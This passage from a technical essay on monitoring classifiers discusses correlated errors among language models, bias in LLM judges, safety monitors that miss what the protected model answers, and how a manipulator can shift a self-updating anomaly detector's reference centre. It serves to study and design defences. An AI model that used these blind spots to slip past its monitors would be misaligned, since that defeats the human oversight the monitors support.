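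*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a simpler measure. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choices would agree 33% of the time. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The problem is worse for a classifier with only two classes, because two models that are both wrong about a message always give the same answer, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

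The models in these studies are now old, but newer evidence agrees. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If their errors had been independent, 15 models that were each only 75% accurate would have reached about 98% by majority vote.

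Shared mistakes also distort evaluations. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of up to 39 others without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

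Safety monitors have the same problem. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that every monitor tested caught a smaller share of the requests the protected model answered than of those it refused, and that combining monitors helped little.

### Missing context

A better monitor does not help much if it lacks the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three language models to judge whether 1,100 claims were supported, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims accepted. Guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though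 the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

In one example, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, because the reply was careful and fluent. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

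As with text-only monitors, no processing of an input can separate right answers from wrong ones if the input looks the same in both cases. A judge's general knowledge can sometimes supply the missing information, so the results for three judges do not set an upper limit for all judges. In a related experiment, checking the answer for internal contradictions reduced the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers were internally consistent.

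The context also has to be the right kind. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check summaries against the news articles they summarized. Adding a correct, human-written summary lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%, apparently because the judge rejected true sentences that the human summary did not mention. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to keep 98% of the detection rate, with slightly more false positives. Only 32 of the study's 81 tested predictions met the standard set in advance, so the finer results are less certain than the main one, which held in all eleven data sets that made up the 1,100 claims. The messaging platform would probably gain more from showing its monitor the previous few messages in a conversation than from paying for a larger model.

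### Whether unseen changes need an adversary

Rabanser and colleagues accept that it is easy to construct input changes that do not show up in a classifier's outputs, because many different inputs produce the same output. They speculate that such changes "may be exceedingly unlikely" without an adversary, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

This is plausible for large changes, because a natural change rarely leaves every score unchanged. In the earlier experiment with handwritten letters, the change stayed hidden only when the scores were deliberately matched.

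A change can also go unnoticed if it affects the outputs only slightly. Suppose the classifier flagged 5% of the new scam messages instead of 1%. That would add about one flag a day, or a seventh of a standard error, and the platform's CUSUM chart would take about 300 days on average to detect it. Some natural changes also barely affect the outputs because the classifier works well, such as a change in the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients. This change is harmless if the classifier is equally accurate for both sexes, but the scores alone cannot show that.

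The speculation therefore applies better to a clinic worried about a broken scanner than to a platform worried about rare missed messages. The platform also has adversaries, so it does not meet the condition that Rabanser and colleagues attach to the speculation.

### Limits when people shape the inputs deliberately

If people adapt their inputs to a monitor, a limit on the monitored rate restricts only that rate, not the underlying harm. Suppose the platform's flag rate stays below its upper limit of 2.94%. If the classifier's error rates have not changed, the true harmful share is below (0.0294 − 0.01)/0.89, or 2.2%. If the classifier now catches a smaller, unknown share of harmful inputs, the flag rate puts no useful limit on the true harmful share.

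A detector that updates itself has a further weakness, because abnormal inputs can contaminate its reference data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far this can go for a simple detector. It keeps the average of recent inputs as its centre and raises an alarm for any input further than a fixed radius from that centre. If a manipulator supplies at most a share ν of the inputs, the expected displacement of the centre, measured in radii, never exceeds

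ν / (1 − ν)

A manipulator who controls 5% of the inputs can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, and one who controls 20% can move it by at most 0.25 radii. The movement is limited because normal inputs pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the centre is computed from a fixed number of recent inputs and the manipulator's share isn't capped, the displacement can grow without limit.

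The result assumes that the detector always accepts normal inputs, and that those inputs stay centred where they were at the start, which is rarely true for long in real streams. A second version drops the first assumption, but requires the detector to return to a safe state and stop updating if its false-alarm rate exceeds a set level. With 5% of inputs manipulated and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the bound rises slightly, to 0.06 radii. Neither version protects against harmful inputs that were already within the radius. On a platform where anyone can open several accounts, it may also be hard to guarantee a cap on one person's share of the inputs.

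### Measuring how much is shared

The most direct measurement of shared blind spots is the monitor's detection rate on the system's own errors. A second classifier could catch 80% of all harmful messages by catching 86% of those the first classifier also catches but only 30% of those the first one misses. Adding the second classifier would then give the platform fewer than one extra catch a day.

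Collecting enough errors is difficult because only about one unflagged message in 870 is harmful. Finding 50 misses by random sampling would take around 43,500 labels, and a rate of 30% measured on those 50 misses would still have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. User complaints reveal misses with less effort, but they leave out harm that recipients do not notice or report. If the monitor is a language model, Kim and colleagues recommend checking its error rates against true labels separately for each model it judges.

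For monitors that test whole batches, the team can plant known changes in copies of archived data and count the changes that the monitors miss together. It might add Portuguese messages, use a faulty translation or insert a group of gambling adverts. Every monitor should run at the same false-alarm rate so that their misses are comparable.

If two monitors each miss 20 of 100 planted changes, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same change about four times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Twelve joint misses would be clear evidence that the monitors share blind spots. Twenty planted changes would be too few for this test, because if each monitor missed four of them, two or more joint misses would occur by chance about one time in six.

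The result depends on which changes the team plants. Many faint changes raise the correlation, because every monitor misses them. The team also cannot plant a kind of change it has not thought of, so it should include real past incidents that surprised it.

Tests with planted changes cannot confirm that joint misses are extremely rare. Even 3,000 planted changes without a joint miss would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

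### Reducing the overlap

A weaker monitor can be more useful than a stronger one if it fails on different inputs from the classifier it monitors. For example, a second classifier that misses 10% of harmful messages, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's, catches 45% of the first one's misses, while one that misses 30% independently of the first catches 70%.

Simple statistics of the raw messages do not depend on what the classifier has learned. For example, the platform could count links to websites that have never appeared before. If there are normally 10 a day and each of the 22 daily scam messages contains one, the count would rise at once to 32. The team has to calculate such statistics before the translation model or any other shared processing changes the text. Most of the changes they detect are harmless, such as a popular new news site, and the link count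 would miss a scam that used no links.

The monitor could also use a different *encoder*, the network that turns a message into features. Changing only the architecture may not be enough. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models with different architectures, and models from other developers. They concluded that training data probably matter more than architecture, but their results are mixed:

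| What the two models have in common | CAPA, basic versions | CAPA, instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Architecture only | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Neither | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

The overlap was smallest when the architecture and training data both differed, so the platform should look for an encoder that differs in both. The comparison covers only a few small models, and a different encoder cannot supply missing context or make hard messages easy.

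Metadata, such as the age of an account or the number of people who have blocked it, does not pass through the text pipeline. Suppose accounts less than a day old normally send 100 of the 2,000 daily messages. If they also send the 22 scam messages, their daily message count rises by about 2.2 standard errors, and a CUSUM chart would typically detect this within four days. The chart would detect nothing if the scam messages came from established accounts, and a successful advertising campaign could set off the same alarm.

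Labelled audits share the fewest blind spots with the classifier, provided that people do the labelling. If a language model suggests the labels, its mistakes may overlap with the classifier's. Reviewers should see the conversation as well as the message, since otherwise they lack the same context the classifier does. They should not see the classifier's decision, which might influence them. The main limits are cost and delay, as the earlier calculation of audit size showed.

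Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the original classifier's accuracy on those. This can find a harmful change with few labels, but it misses any change that the second classifier cannot detect, so it cannot replace random audits.
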